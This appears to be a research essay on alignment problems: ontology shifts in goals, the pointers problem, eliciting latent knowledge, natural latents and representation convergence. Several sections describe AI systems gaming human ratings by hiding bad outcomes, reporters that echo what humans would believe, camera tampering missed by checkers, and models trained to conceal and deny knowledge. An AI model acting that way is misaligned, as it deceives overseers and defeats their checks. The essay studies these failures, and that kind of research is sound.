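Yudkowsky thinks that some rebinding decisions are moral or practical judgements, which comparing models could not settle. Suppose the diamond maximiser learns nuclear physics and starts looking for carbon nuclei. Most have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds. The designers, who thought of carbon atoms as indivisible and all alike, never considered whether a crystal of carbon-14 would count as diamond.

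The Arbital page gives two definitions of carbon that differ on whether carbon-14 counts. In one passage the agent redefines carbon as any nucleus with exactly six protons, which includes carbon-14. In another it looks for objects with six particles of each of three kinds, which fits the electrons, protons and neutrons of carbon-12 but excludes carbon-14. This narrower definition would also exclude carbon-13, which makes up about 1.1 percent of natural carbon. An atom counts towards the total only if its four neighbours are carbon too, so about 5 percent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would not count. A maximiser using that definition would have a reason to take existing diamonds apart and rebuild them without the heavier atoms.

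Someone who wanted diamonds for jewellery would find it absurd to exclude carbon-14, but someone who wanted them to last for a million years might well do so, since half of any sample of carbon-14 decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Both could know all the physics and still disagree, because they want diamonds for different reasons.

The same thing happens with the category of a person. People are used to caring about whole human minds, and then they learn that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have some of those parts. They can plan and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and lack recursive language, the ability to build phrases inside other phrases. Scientists could know everything about chimpanzee brains and still not know how much people should care about chimpanzees. An AI that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would have to draw a line somewhere,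 and where it drew the line would determine how it treated chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky suggests separating the technical part of rebinding from the part that involves such judgements. Researchers could first ask how an agent should redefine carbon if all carbon atoms had the same number of neutrons, and then ask how it should recognise borderline cases and refer them to people. This seems sensible, but it depends on the agent noticing that a case is borderline. In the corridor, φ gives the fourth square a value of exactly 1, with no sign that the designer might have meant something else.

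People go through similar crises, and their experience is only partly reassuring. Some who learn that the world consists of atoms feel that love and free will have no place in it, because neither appears in the new description. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith. She may find a new reason to keep helping the poor but drop other goals that rested on the Bible. Her new beliefs about the world don't determine which goals she should keep, so she has to decide what she cared about in the first place. De Blanc proposes studying how people do this, since an AI meant to serve human values may need to reinterpret them as people would.

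### Is the problem a product of hard-coding?

A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the diamond example creates the problem by writing a goal directly into a fixed description of the world, which everybody agrees would be hopeless for human values anyway. The commenter was probably Christiano, who was commenting elsewhere on the site in December 2015. He suggests that an AI could instead learn from its perceptions what a word such as "programmer" refers to. If its model of physics later changed, the same learning process could find the programmers again, and the AI's beliefs about them would probably adjust along with its other beliefs.

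In a later comment he reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection. He also says that the MIRI researchers he pressed on the point all fell back on a subtler justification that nobody had published. He still thinks getting an agent to care about the outside world is a real problem, but finds the diamond maximiser a strange way to describe it.

The history of chemistry supports him on hand-written definitions. Chemists could still identify carbon after physicists discovered the nucleus, because they had samples of it and could study what the samples were made of. An AI that learned about diamonds from examples might adapt in the same way. AIXI-atomic could not, because its designers had ruled out every hypothesis in which carbon has parts.

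But learning from examples may attach a goal to the wrong thing from the start, as it did for the AI that mistook *c* for *b*. An AI that learned from photographs to pursue whatever looks like a diamond would keep doing so however much its understanding of physics changed. The objection also assumes that when an AI's concept of diamond changes, its goal will change with it. That seems likely if the AI's goal is to make whatever "diamond" refers to, but less so if training taught it to pursue particular features that used to go along with diamonds.

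In later work, Christiano and colleagues treat a version of the problem as central. They consider a neural network whose concepts are not hard-coded but learned by predicting what cameras will show. They ask how people could find out what the network has learned about things the cameras don't show, and they identify the mismatch between its concepts and human ones as a crucial obstacle. This is compatible with the earlier objection, which concerned goals written into a fixed ontology and left open how else an AI might come to care about the world.

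"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) suggests that the mismatch will probably not look much like the diamond story, since people and AIs are unlikely to disagree about fundamental physics in a way that matters here. An AI might instead predict social change from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual believes or wants. The paper's main concern is networks whose internal workings have no simple relation to human concepts. How serious this is remains unclear, and the paper leaves open whether it makes up 5 percent or 50 percent of the remaining difficulty in getting an AI to report what it knows.

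Learning does not remove the need for value judgements either. An AI that learned about diamonds from a jeweller's stock would still either count carbon-14 or exclude it, and its training data would not show which people wanted. Christiano and colleagues deliberately aim only for an AI that reliably reports whether a diamond is still in its vault, and they set aside cases such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years. That may be enough if the AI keeps the world fairly familiar, but it offers less protection if the AI optimises hard enough to make strange cases common.

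Pärnpuu also argues that building AIs to choose and revise their own goals, as some researchers want to do, would not avoid the problem. Even with no original goal to preserve, such an AI would have to carry its current goals from one model to the next, or its actions would stop producing the results it intended. This is true, but the AI could do so to its own satisfaction without keeping anything its designers cared about.

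Designers might also manage without a general solution if they can keep up with the AI's changes. Pärnpuu noted in 2016 that the problem was not yet a practical one, because programmers could still adjust their systems by hand. Yudkowsky also thinks it is among the difficulties that people are more likely to avoid in practice, at least with an AI that carries out limited tasks using known algorithms. Programmers might be able to read each update to its model, or most updates might leave the important concepts unchanged. Both depend on people recognising those concepts in the model, which is much harder with a neural network than with a program that marks every carbon atom with a 6.

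## How could an AI be pointed at the things people care about?

Designers have to know what a goal refers to before they can look for it inside an AI's model. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, someone who wants others to be happy wants them to actually be happy, so an AI that only convinced that person that others were happy would have failed.

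Wentworth imagines an AI that learns someone's values by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the pictures barely cover. The person doesn't notice the genocide, but would hate that world if they knew about it.

Suppose people would give a peaceful world 100 points and a world with a genocide 0, and they believe that 98 percent of the worlds that look peaceful really are. They will then give 98 points to every world that looks peaceful, including those with a hidden genocide. A world whose newspapers show mass graves gets 0. An AI that maximises these scores gains 98 points either by preventing a genocide or by keeping it out of the news, so it will do whichever is easier.

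The person could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. Wentworth thinks this would work only if the person could trace all the consequences of each action, had an accurate model of the world, and had concepts that covered what the AI was proposing. A medieval farmer asked to rank plans for genetic engineering would meet none of these conditions.

Watching what people do has a different limitation, which is that people can care about things that don't affect their choices. For example, someone may care about a stranger whose life they will never affect. The stranger's happiness then adds the same amount to the value of every option the person has, so it doesn't change which one they choose.

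In Wentworth's account, a pointer from a person's values to the world can fail in several ways:

- The AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to the variable. A person may think of depression as a single condition, while the AI models dozens of symptoms that reinforce one another and has no variable for depression itself.
- The person may never have worked out the variable's value. Nobody has an estimate of how happy each stranger is, although many people care about strangers.
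- The data may not settle it. A family may want a relative who vanished ten years ago to be living happily somewhere and never find out.
- The person's model may be wrong, so that the variable refers to nothing at all. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

Ghosts that don't exist can still pose a problem if a person's other values depend on pleasing them. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, imagines a person who tries above all to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and who gives this as their reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. An AI might predict exactly what this person would value after learning that there are no ghosts. But the person might not trust their own reaction to such a shock, and might want to think about it with more wisdom than they now have, so the prediction would not tell the AI what to aim for.

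One reply is that few people's values depend on a single belief. Someone who stopped believing in ghosts would probably still protect their family, and someone who lit incense for the ghosts may also have liked the smell. A complete collapse of a person's values is therefore unlikely, but the AI would still have to decide which of the person's reasons mattered.

Wentworth thinks an AI that uses a person's model of the world will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but the things the person cares about may not be defined in a better model. He considers this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates people. He expects that kind of AI to have mostly unrelated problems that come from human shortcomings. He does expect pointers to some things to work. Trees, for example, follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could discover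 that studying one tree tells you about others. In later work on natural latents, Wentworth asks when different minds must share a concept in this way.

Demski suggests a partial way out of the dilemma. A patient can believe that a good psychiatrist judges depression better than the patient does, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly, an AI could pursue people's values using whichever models people believe keep track of the things they care about. People would have to believe that the AI's estimates match the truth, not just their own estimates, because the AI could make people's estimates match its own by fooling them. This approach doesn't require a complete translation between the AI's model and people's, but people need grounds for their trust. Psychiatrists earn trust partly because people can see patients recover, but people couldn't make a similar check on a genocide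 that was hidden from them.

### Food in Alice's stomach

Some values are hard to transfer even when both parties understand every word. In Taylor's example, Alice wants food in her own stomach. That is, she wants food(me, *w*) to be high, where food(*x*, *w*) is the amount of food in *x*'s stomach in world *w*. If a designer copies that goal into Bob unchanged, "me" refers to Bob, so Bob feeds himself. To help Alice, Bob needs the goal of making food(Alice, *w*) high.

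Taylor's "semantic theory of relativity" would have to provide a general rule for translating meanings, as physics does for motion. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30, someone on the platform will see the passenger moving at 31. Translating between the two views only requires adding the train's speed, and this works whatever the moving object is, including a dog or a rolling bottle.

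The meaning of a phrase like "what I find beautiful" depends on the details of Alice's mind, so replacing "me" with "Alice" is not enough. The rule must also specify which version of Alice counts. If the AI goes by her taste at the time she looks at something, it can succeed by changing her taste to suit whatever is easiest to make. Using her taste today prevents this, but the AI will then ignore any tastes she later develops on her own. Physics has no equivalent of this choice, because changing an observer's frame of reference doesn't require deciding which frame the observer ought to have.

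The critic who thought any serious AI would understand such differences between people also asked why values should be harder to point to than other complicated things. In machine learning, developers often reach a target that nobody can define by first training a model on a broader task that requires understanding the target, then using examples to narrow it down. Children also seem to learn what other people want from examples.

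Taylor again answered that understanding what people want is different from specifying it, and that trainers cannot check what an AI reports about people's wants. She acknowledged that her worry would not apply in the same way if people built the AI with an understanding of how to encode indexical goals.

The critic seems to be right about hunger. Trainers can reward Bob for feeding Alice and not for feeding himself, because they can see who ate. With enough varied examples, an AI might well learn the general pattern. The method becomes less reliable as the results become harder to see, and the hidden genocide is an extreme case. The AI may have information about hidden results that its trainers lack, so getting it to report that information would help a great deal.

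### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues call this task eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They illustrate it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they like.

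Some of those actions will be too complicated for people to follow. One plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The camera would still show a diamond after the theft, but the predictor must represent the swap in some form, or it could not have predicted that footage.

The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard cases.

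To see how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayesian networks. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". A direct translator finds the value of the human's variable by searching the predictor's variables for the diamond. A human simulator ignores most of the predictor's information and works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted footage would believe.

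| What happens | Used in training? | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in every training case, so they have the same training error, and adding more cases of the same kind will not distinguish them. Labelling mistakes give the human simulator an advantage. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases and the predictor contains the correct information, the direct translator will be marked wrong on all 50, while a perfect human simulator will reproduce the mistakes and be marked right.

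Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a situation where it would fail. In one proposal, a person operates the vault and tries to fool the onlookers, then labels the results, knowing which tricks were used. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough onlooker. If the operator could have used any of a hundred software flaws, the thorough imitator checks for all of them, but it still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

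AI assistants might then help people learn the missing physics. But training a neural network to predict events may take much less computation than training assistants that can explain them, so the predictor could stay ahead of what people understand. Another proposal is to search for the change to the human's own model that makes its predictions most accurate. But the resulting model might have no variable for a diamond or a robber, so a person who adopted it could predict the footage but not say whether the diamond was safe.

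The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, also invited outside proposals. One strategy in ARC's *ELK prize results* relies on the fact that a human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning. Designers could train another model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and treat success as a warning sign. But an honest reporter also needs human concepts to translate into, so some success would not prove that the reporter was a simulator.

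These counterexamples show that a method could fail, which is all the game requires, but not how often it would. Training might produce the direct translator if translating takes less computation than simulating a person, or the simulator if the predictor's concepts are very hard to translate.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. The trainers' feedback can't depend directly on facts they don't observe. In one of the paper's examples, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from snippets an engineer has assessed, and must then judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

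Their first result applies when the engineer makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn the pattern in them. Every AI that is fully capable of earning the training reward will then give the engineer's answers instead of its own. Their other result applies when the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce an AI that imitates the engineer, provided the training process does not favor some AIs over others that are equally capable on the training cases.

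The paper's title overstates its result. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but real training methods favour some equally good solutions over others, and nobody knows whether they favour honest ones. The theorem also covers only methods that judge an AI by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers use the same set of variables, so their result does not depend on the AI having alien concepts. Solving ontology identification would therefore not be enough to make an AI honest.

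### What have researchers managed to extract?

Looking inside the network might separate the two reporters even if behaviour can't. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises earlier work by Burns and colleagues, who found directions in a language model's internal activity that track whether statements are true, without using labels for which statements were true. Their technique records the model's activity on a yes-or-no question with each answer attached. It then looks for a weighted sum of that activity that behaves like a probability, so that if "yes" gets 0.9, "no" gets about 0.1.

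Many things other than truth are consistent in this way. A person fooled by the fake diamond would give a high probability to "the diamond is there" and a low one to "the diamond is gone". Consistency alone can't distinguish the model's own estimate of what is true from its prediction of what a person would believe.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes using such knowledge by training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it which kind will judge each answer. People would then ask the trained model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This relies on the model generalizing to an evaluator better than any in training. A model that had learned to satisfy evaluators only up to the quality of the best one in training would fit the same data.

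Other researchers have deliberately given models secrets to test whether a method finds them. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe a particular word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. They tried some methods that used only the model's replies and others that examined its internal activity. One of the internal methods, the logit lens, reads the activity in the middle of the network as though it were about to become the next word. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Both kinds of method, reply-based and internal, recovered the word.

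In a larger test the same year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but would not admit to knowing the user's gender. A second language model, acting as an auditor, tried to guess the secret using various techniques. In every setting, the most effective techniques involved writing the first few words of the trained model's reply and letting it finish the sentence, which required no access to its internal activity.

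*MechELK* (2026) combines several ways of looking inside a model. It first locates parts of the network that seem to hold the relevant knowledge, then intervenes on them to check that they affect the answer and don't just correlate with it. Finally, it adjusts the model's activity, but not its weights, to bring the knowledge out. The preprint reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's visible answer was wrong or evasive.

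That rate would be useful for auditing a model, but much less so for safeguarding the vault. Suppose a checker caught 78.3 percent of plans that tamper with the camera, and the AI considered ten such plans, each with an independent chance of escaping notice. There would be a 91 percent chance that the checker missed at least one. An AI that searches for the plan with the best score would then be likely to choose a plan the checker missed.

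Still, these experiments are encouraging about current models, because researchers can often uncover information that a model denies having. But the secrets were things like a word or a user's gender, which people already have concepts for, and researchers could score each guess because they had chosen the secrets themselves. A predictor with no variable for the diamond would be a much harder test. Researchers would have to recognise the relevant knowledge without a familiar concept to look for, and perhaps without knowing the right answer.

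### Can easy examples carry a concept far enough?

One response to the ELK report argues that no automatic method could safely find human concepts in an AI's model from a narrow set of examples. Such a method would take people's answers to a factual question in easy cases and produce a reporter. To be safe, the reporter must never answer yes when the true answer is no, though it may answer no when the true answer is yes. To be useful, it must correctly answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

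People could add the new case to the easy set and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the enlarged set, they could repeat this until they had covered every case. A guarantee of one small step would then extend to situations completely unlike the original examples.

In such situations, the right way to extend a concept may depend on what people want it for. Suppose an operation turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. All its organs work, but its molecules are reversed, so it can't live on any food on Earth and will starve. A reporter trained on ordinary dogs might call it healthy. If a machine did the same thing to the diamond, nobody would mind. To treat the two cases differently, a reporter needs information about why people care about dogs and diamonds, but its training examples contained only factual answers, so it is unclear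 where that information could have come from. Proponents of this argument conclude that such a method is probably impossible, though they admit that they have no proof.

Critics say the argument shifts from questions that have clear answers to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. Repeating the method will not reach the doubtful cases if they were never part of the set, and if they were part of it, there was little reason to believe the guarantee.

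A reporter could also answer "unclear". A planner that looks for futures in which the diamond is unmistakably safe can then avoid the strange cases without anyone having to decide them. The proponents reply that recognising a strange case also takes knowledge of people's values. For example, an owner who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would see no important difference between rotating a dog, which is harmless, and mirroring it, which is fatal. Some critics answer that a reporter might limit itself to answers that follow fairly directly from its examples. It would leave much unanswered, but it might still settle many questions that people can't.

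The argument also leaves out the predictor as a possible source of the missing information. The labelled answers may not cover why people keep dogs, but the predictor has learned from a world with dogs and owners, and may predict that this dog will starve. An owner could find out by asking whether the dog will be able to eat, if they think of the question and the reporter's answer matches the prediction.

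## Do different minds form the same concepts?

Designers could transfer a human concept to an AI's model much more easily if the AI had already formed that concept itself. They would still have to find it in the model, but a few examples might be enough to identify it. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that AIs will often form the same concepts as humans, because certain concepts are useful to almost any mind that has to predict the world.

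People, at least, seem to share concepts before they share words. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. If each example only tells the baby whether something is a dog, five examples can separate at most 32 possible meanings, vastly fewer than the number of ways to divide up what a baby sees. The baby must therefore have narrowed down the possibilities before hearing the word.

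### When is a translation guaranteed?

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about some data but explain it with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. They divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and call Alice's latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
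- **Redundancy.** Alice can compute Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk. Once you know the temperature, learning the exact state of one chunk doesn't help you predict the state of another chunk far away.

The proof for two parts uses redundancy, which gives Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Bob's latent Λ′ can be any variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent.

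1. Fix a value of Λ′. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. These two copies of Λ are also always equal. Bob agrees about this, because he makes the same predictions as Alice.
3. Let *p* be the probability, given Λ′, that the first copy has some value *v*. The second copy has the same probability. Since the copies are independent, the chance that both equal *v* is *p*². Since they are always equal, that chance is also *p*.
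4. So *p* = *p*², which means that *p* is 0 or 1. Exactly one value of Λ is possible, and Λ′ determines it.

The proof requires Alice's latent to be redundant, but doesn't require it to mediate. If it does mediate and Bob's latent is also natural, the same argument works in the other direction, so each latent determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker condition is enough. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, learning X₂ tells him nothing more about it. For Alice's guarantee to hold in that case, she must be able to compute Λ from X₁ alone. Bob might instead use X₂, so she must also be able to compute Λ from X₂ alone.

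### Two runs of a coin

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate it with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and starts out thinking every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again.

Given the bias, the two runs are independent. They also usually have the same majority. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, each run will have about 700 heads. But if it lands heads 51 percent of the time, the two runs will have opposite majorities more than a third of the time. Averaged over all the coins Carol might have, the uncertainty about the first run's majority is 0.058 bits once the second run is known, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of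 uncertainty about the majority.

Bob might never think about bias and instead describe the coin by its centre of mass and the way Carol throws it. His description may look strange to Carol, but if it accounts for everything the two runs have in common, it must also come close to determining the majority.

Carol may also care how the first flip landed, perhaps because she bet on it. The second run contains no trace of that flip, so Bob's latent could leave it out and still explain everything the runs share. Many things people value are like that flip. For example, the pain of a stranger whom nobody sees may leave few traces elsewhere, and the theorem does not guarantee that another mind's concepts will cover it.

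### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the data into the same parts and that each fully explains how those parts are related. Its most demanding assumption is that they make the same predictions.

Suppose Alice believes that a certain fever and rash always occur together, and calls their cause "the pox". Bob has seen more patients and knows that the symptoms come from two separate infections that usually spread together. When a patient has the fever without the rash, the fever suggests the pox but the missing rash suggests otherwise, and nothing Bob knows settles whether the patient has it. Taylor's argument concerns AIs that predict much better than people do, so this problem is likely to arise in some of the cases that worry her.

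But Alice and Bob only need to agree about the two parts in question. An AI may know far more than we do about economies and still make the same predictions about a tank of gas. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this is why some scientific concepts survive a change of theory. If the old theory was right about two parts of the world, and the new one explains everything that connects them, a natural latent in the old theory remains in the new one. De Blanc's agent, which had to keep a region at a certain temperature, might therefore lose its concept of an atom but keep its concept of temperature.

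Approximation causes more trouble when an AI is optimising. Suppose Alice's and Bob's versions of a yes-or-no concept differ in one situation in a million, which adds at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty. An AI that searches millions of possible futures for the best score may still choose one where the two versions differ. The theorem concerns average agreement over the situations Alice and Bob expect, but a powerful optimiser can make unexpected situations common.

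The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. If Bob's latent is all of X₁, Alice's latent is a function of it only in the sense that a dog's breed is a function of the pixels in its photograph. In an online discussion, Wentworth imagined an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model would contain people and their concepts, but it would not use those concepts in its own reasoning. To give it a human goal, designers would have to restate the goal in terms of quantum fields.

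Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to think that real systems would keep natural latents in a more usable form. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything two parts share, so a system with limited room to pass information along has a reason to store it. It is also the largest variable that either part reveals alone, so a system that has to cope with missing inputs has a reason to track it. These pressures are plausible for any system with limited resources, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions, without proof.

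Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. For example, a father's height helps predict his son's, but no fact that you could determine exactly from either height alone accounts for the correlation.

### Filing knowledge for later questions

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers concepts that apply to only some parts of the data. Demski explains it in *Condensation* by imagining an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once. A clerk then fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to keep the total text as short as possible.

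Suppose visitors ask about three ferries. All three follow either the summer or the winter timetable, and each leaves from one of two piers. If every possibility is equally likely and independent of the others, the timetable is one bit of information and each pier is another. The numbers below show how many bits the clerk has to fetch:

| How the desk files its knowledge | One ferry | Two ferries | Three ferries |
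|---|---|---|---|
| A complete notebook for each ferry | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A shared timetable notebook and a pier notebook for each ferry | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With the last arrangement, the visitor reads exactly as much information as the answers contain, whatever the questions. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. By the standard of ordinary data compression, this arrangement is no better than the single notebook, because both store four bits in total. Condensation favours the arrangement that separates the timetable from the piers, as a person thinking about the ferries would.

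Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must approximately correspond, though individual notebooks need not match. Another desk might record whether a ferry is at "the usual pier for the season" or "the other one". That notebook doesn't identify a pier by itself, but with the timetable it identifies the same pier. The two desks' notebooks agree when each is read with the more widely shared notebooks it depends on.

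The timetable in this example is a natural latent because you can work it out from the answer for any one ferry, and the answers are otherwise unrelated. A natural latent treats everything the parts share as a single variable. Condensation can sort what they share into several concepts of different scope, and can also include details that concern only one ferry. This difference could matter for human values. We could learn from either of two large groups of people that humans dislike pain, but the groups also share anatomy, common illusions and perhaps a language. A natural latent has to account for all of that, so it would not separate the values from the rest. A condensation might separate them if the questions people ask about values differ enough from those they ask about anatomy.

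Demski is enthusiastic about the theory but lists serious limits. Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible even to approximate. The theory accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it. It also assumes that visitors ask several questions together and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag. Demski finds both assumptions hard to justify except by their results.

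The two minds must also be answering the same questions. An AI that never has to say whether a dog is contented has less reason to organise its knowledge around contentment. Eisenstat sees the theory as describing what different minds have in common, without supposing that there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski observes that the mathematics goes further, giving conditions under which one set of concepts is correct, apart from differences in how people express it.

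### Do today's networks agree with one another?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or training data, or if one handles text and another images. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers give two networks matching inputs and check whether they arrange the points in similar ways. In the original comparisons, more capable models had more similar arrangements.

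*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can raise these scores by itself. Width might do this because unrelated points in a space with thousands of dimensions all tend to lie about equally far apart, so two unrelated networks can produce similar tables of distances. Deeper networks also provide more layers to compare. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 pairings, and two with 24 allow 576, so a researcher who reports the best match is more likely to find a good one by luck.

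To make the correction, researchers repeatedly shuffle how the inputs are paired, so that they might compare one network's representation of a dog with the other's of a teapot, and recalculate the score each time. This shows how much similarity to expect by chance from networks of that size.

After this correction, the trend towards agreement on the overall arrangement largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which points are neighbours, even across different kinds of data, but not on the distances between those neighbours. Two networks might both place wolves near dogs and foxes, yet differ in how much closer they place wolves to dogs. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* warns that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it is unclear how to interpret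 the contrast.

Shared neighbourhoods are good evidence that networks sort familiar things into similar groups, which would help designers locate a concept such as "dog". But to choose between two very unusual futures, an AI also needs a way to judge how good each one is, and knowing which ordinary scenes resemble each other does not provide that.

The agreement may also come from the training data. Most of these networks learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, and the cameras record roughly the range of light that human eyes can see. Networks could therefore converge on a human view of the world even if it isn't the only natural one. Adding satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also designed the instruments that produce them. If this explanation is right, the agreement is reassuring for alignment only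 while developers keep training AI mainly on human data.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never studied a human game. Grandmasters who examined its play took up some of its ideas, such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board early in an attack. People can evidently learn a new concept from a machine if it gives them enough examples. Chess makes this unusually easy, because a player can try the idea and see whether it wins. Someone who learned a new concept of social influence from an AI might have no comparable test. We can also learn an AI's concepts without finding out whether it has ours.

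### Are human values as natural as trees?

Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate well. His best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) was that Yudkowsky is so much more pessimistic because he rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least where it matters. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had written that the contents of the language model GPT-3 were "very likely, incredibly alien".

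Wentworth agrees about what would follow if that were true. An AI without any faithful version of human concepts could not be given human values, or even follow instructions reliably, because the words would mean something different to it. If it wanted to keep humans around, it might replace them with something that needed fewer resources and fitted its own idea of a human. Wentworth would find a 99 percent chance of doom reasonable in such a world, but he puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

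He admits that this version is oversimplified. A translation would probably exist but be very long in the AI's internal language, so designers would need great precision to instil it. Each extra bit in the description doubles the number of other descriptions of the same length that they would have to avoid.

In his reply, Yudkowsky took a more moderate view than the one Wentworth had attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because the concept of an electron is useful for predicting the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions, and the least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, whether a proof is "easy to understand" depends on the reader, and an AI that experiences nothing like effort might instead sort proofs by which of seven methods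 would solve them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

One commenter gave "appealing" as an example of a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of non-reflective ones. Another reader disputed the marriage example, because after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that a couple were never married while their neighbours say that they were. The distinction is a matter of degree, but values seem to lie towards the reflective end. People care about their own feelings and about having some control over their futures, whereas a robot built to reduce the amount of blue in the world cares about itself only if it is blue.

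An AI could still need these concepts to predict people. A right-handed toolmaker can learn which scissors will feel awkward to left-handed customers, even though he finds them comfortable. Wentworth thinks "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept in the same way, even for an AI that would never apply it to its own thinking. Another participant expects any efficient model of people to include their values fairly explicitly, and perhaps what they would value after more reflection. Someone who knows the right answers to an exam can better predict students' mistakes. Similarly, an AI that knows what people want may find it easier to predict their confused attempts to explain it.

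This seems right, and it makes it more likely that designers could find something like human values inside an AI, but it does not make the AI care about them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that current AIs understand concepts such as honesty very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape the AIs' motivations.

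Accurate prediction might also lead an AI away from human concepts. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* believes that powerful AIs will understand people perfectly well but that the natural abstraction hypothesis is still false. Human concepts lead to some prediction errors, and an AI that made far fewer might have to use very different concepts. It could still use the human ones to model how people think, much as a historian can reason about the four humours without using them to treat a patient.

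Wentworth later came to doubt that corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky approaches the idea by asking an AI to imagine building another AI, knowing that it makes mistakes itself, and to consider how it would want the second AI to behave. Wentworth replies that this is a reflective way of describing behaviour that may be quite simple. He thinks it could closely resemble the way agents treat goals that are only steps towards something else. Someone who cuts planks for a house stops when the plan changes, and doesn't damage the rest of the house to get more wood. If corrigibility is like that, it may be much easier to convey than human values, but so far this is only a suggestion.

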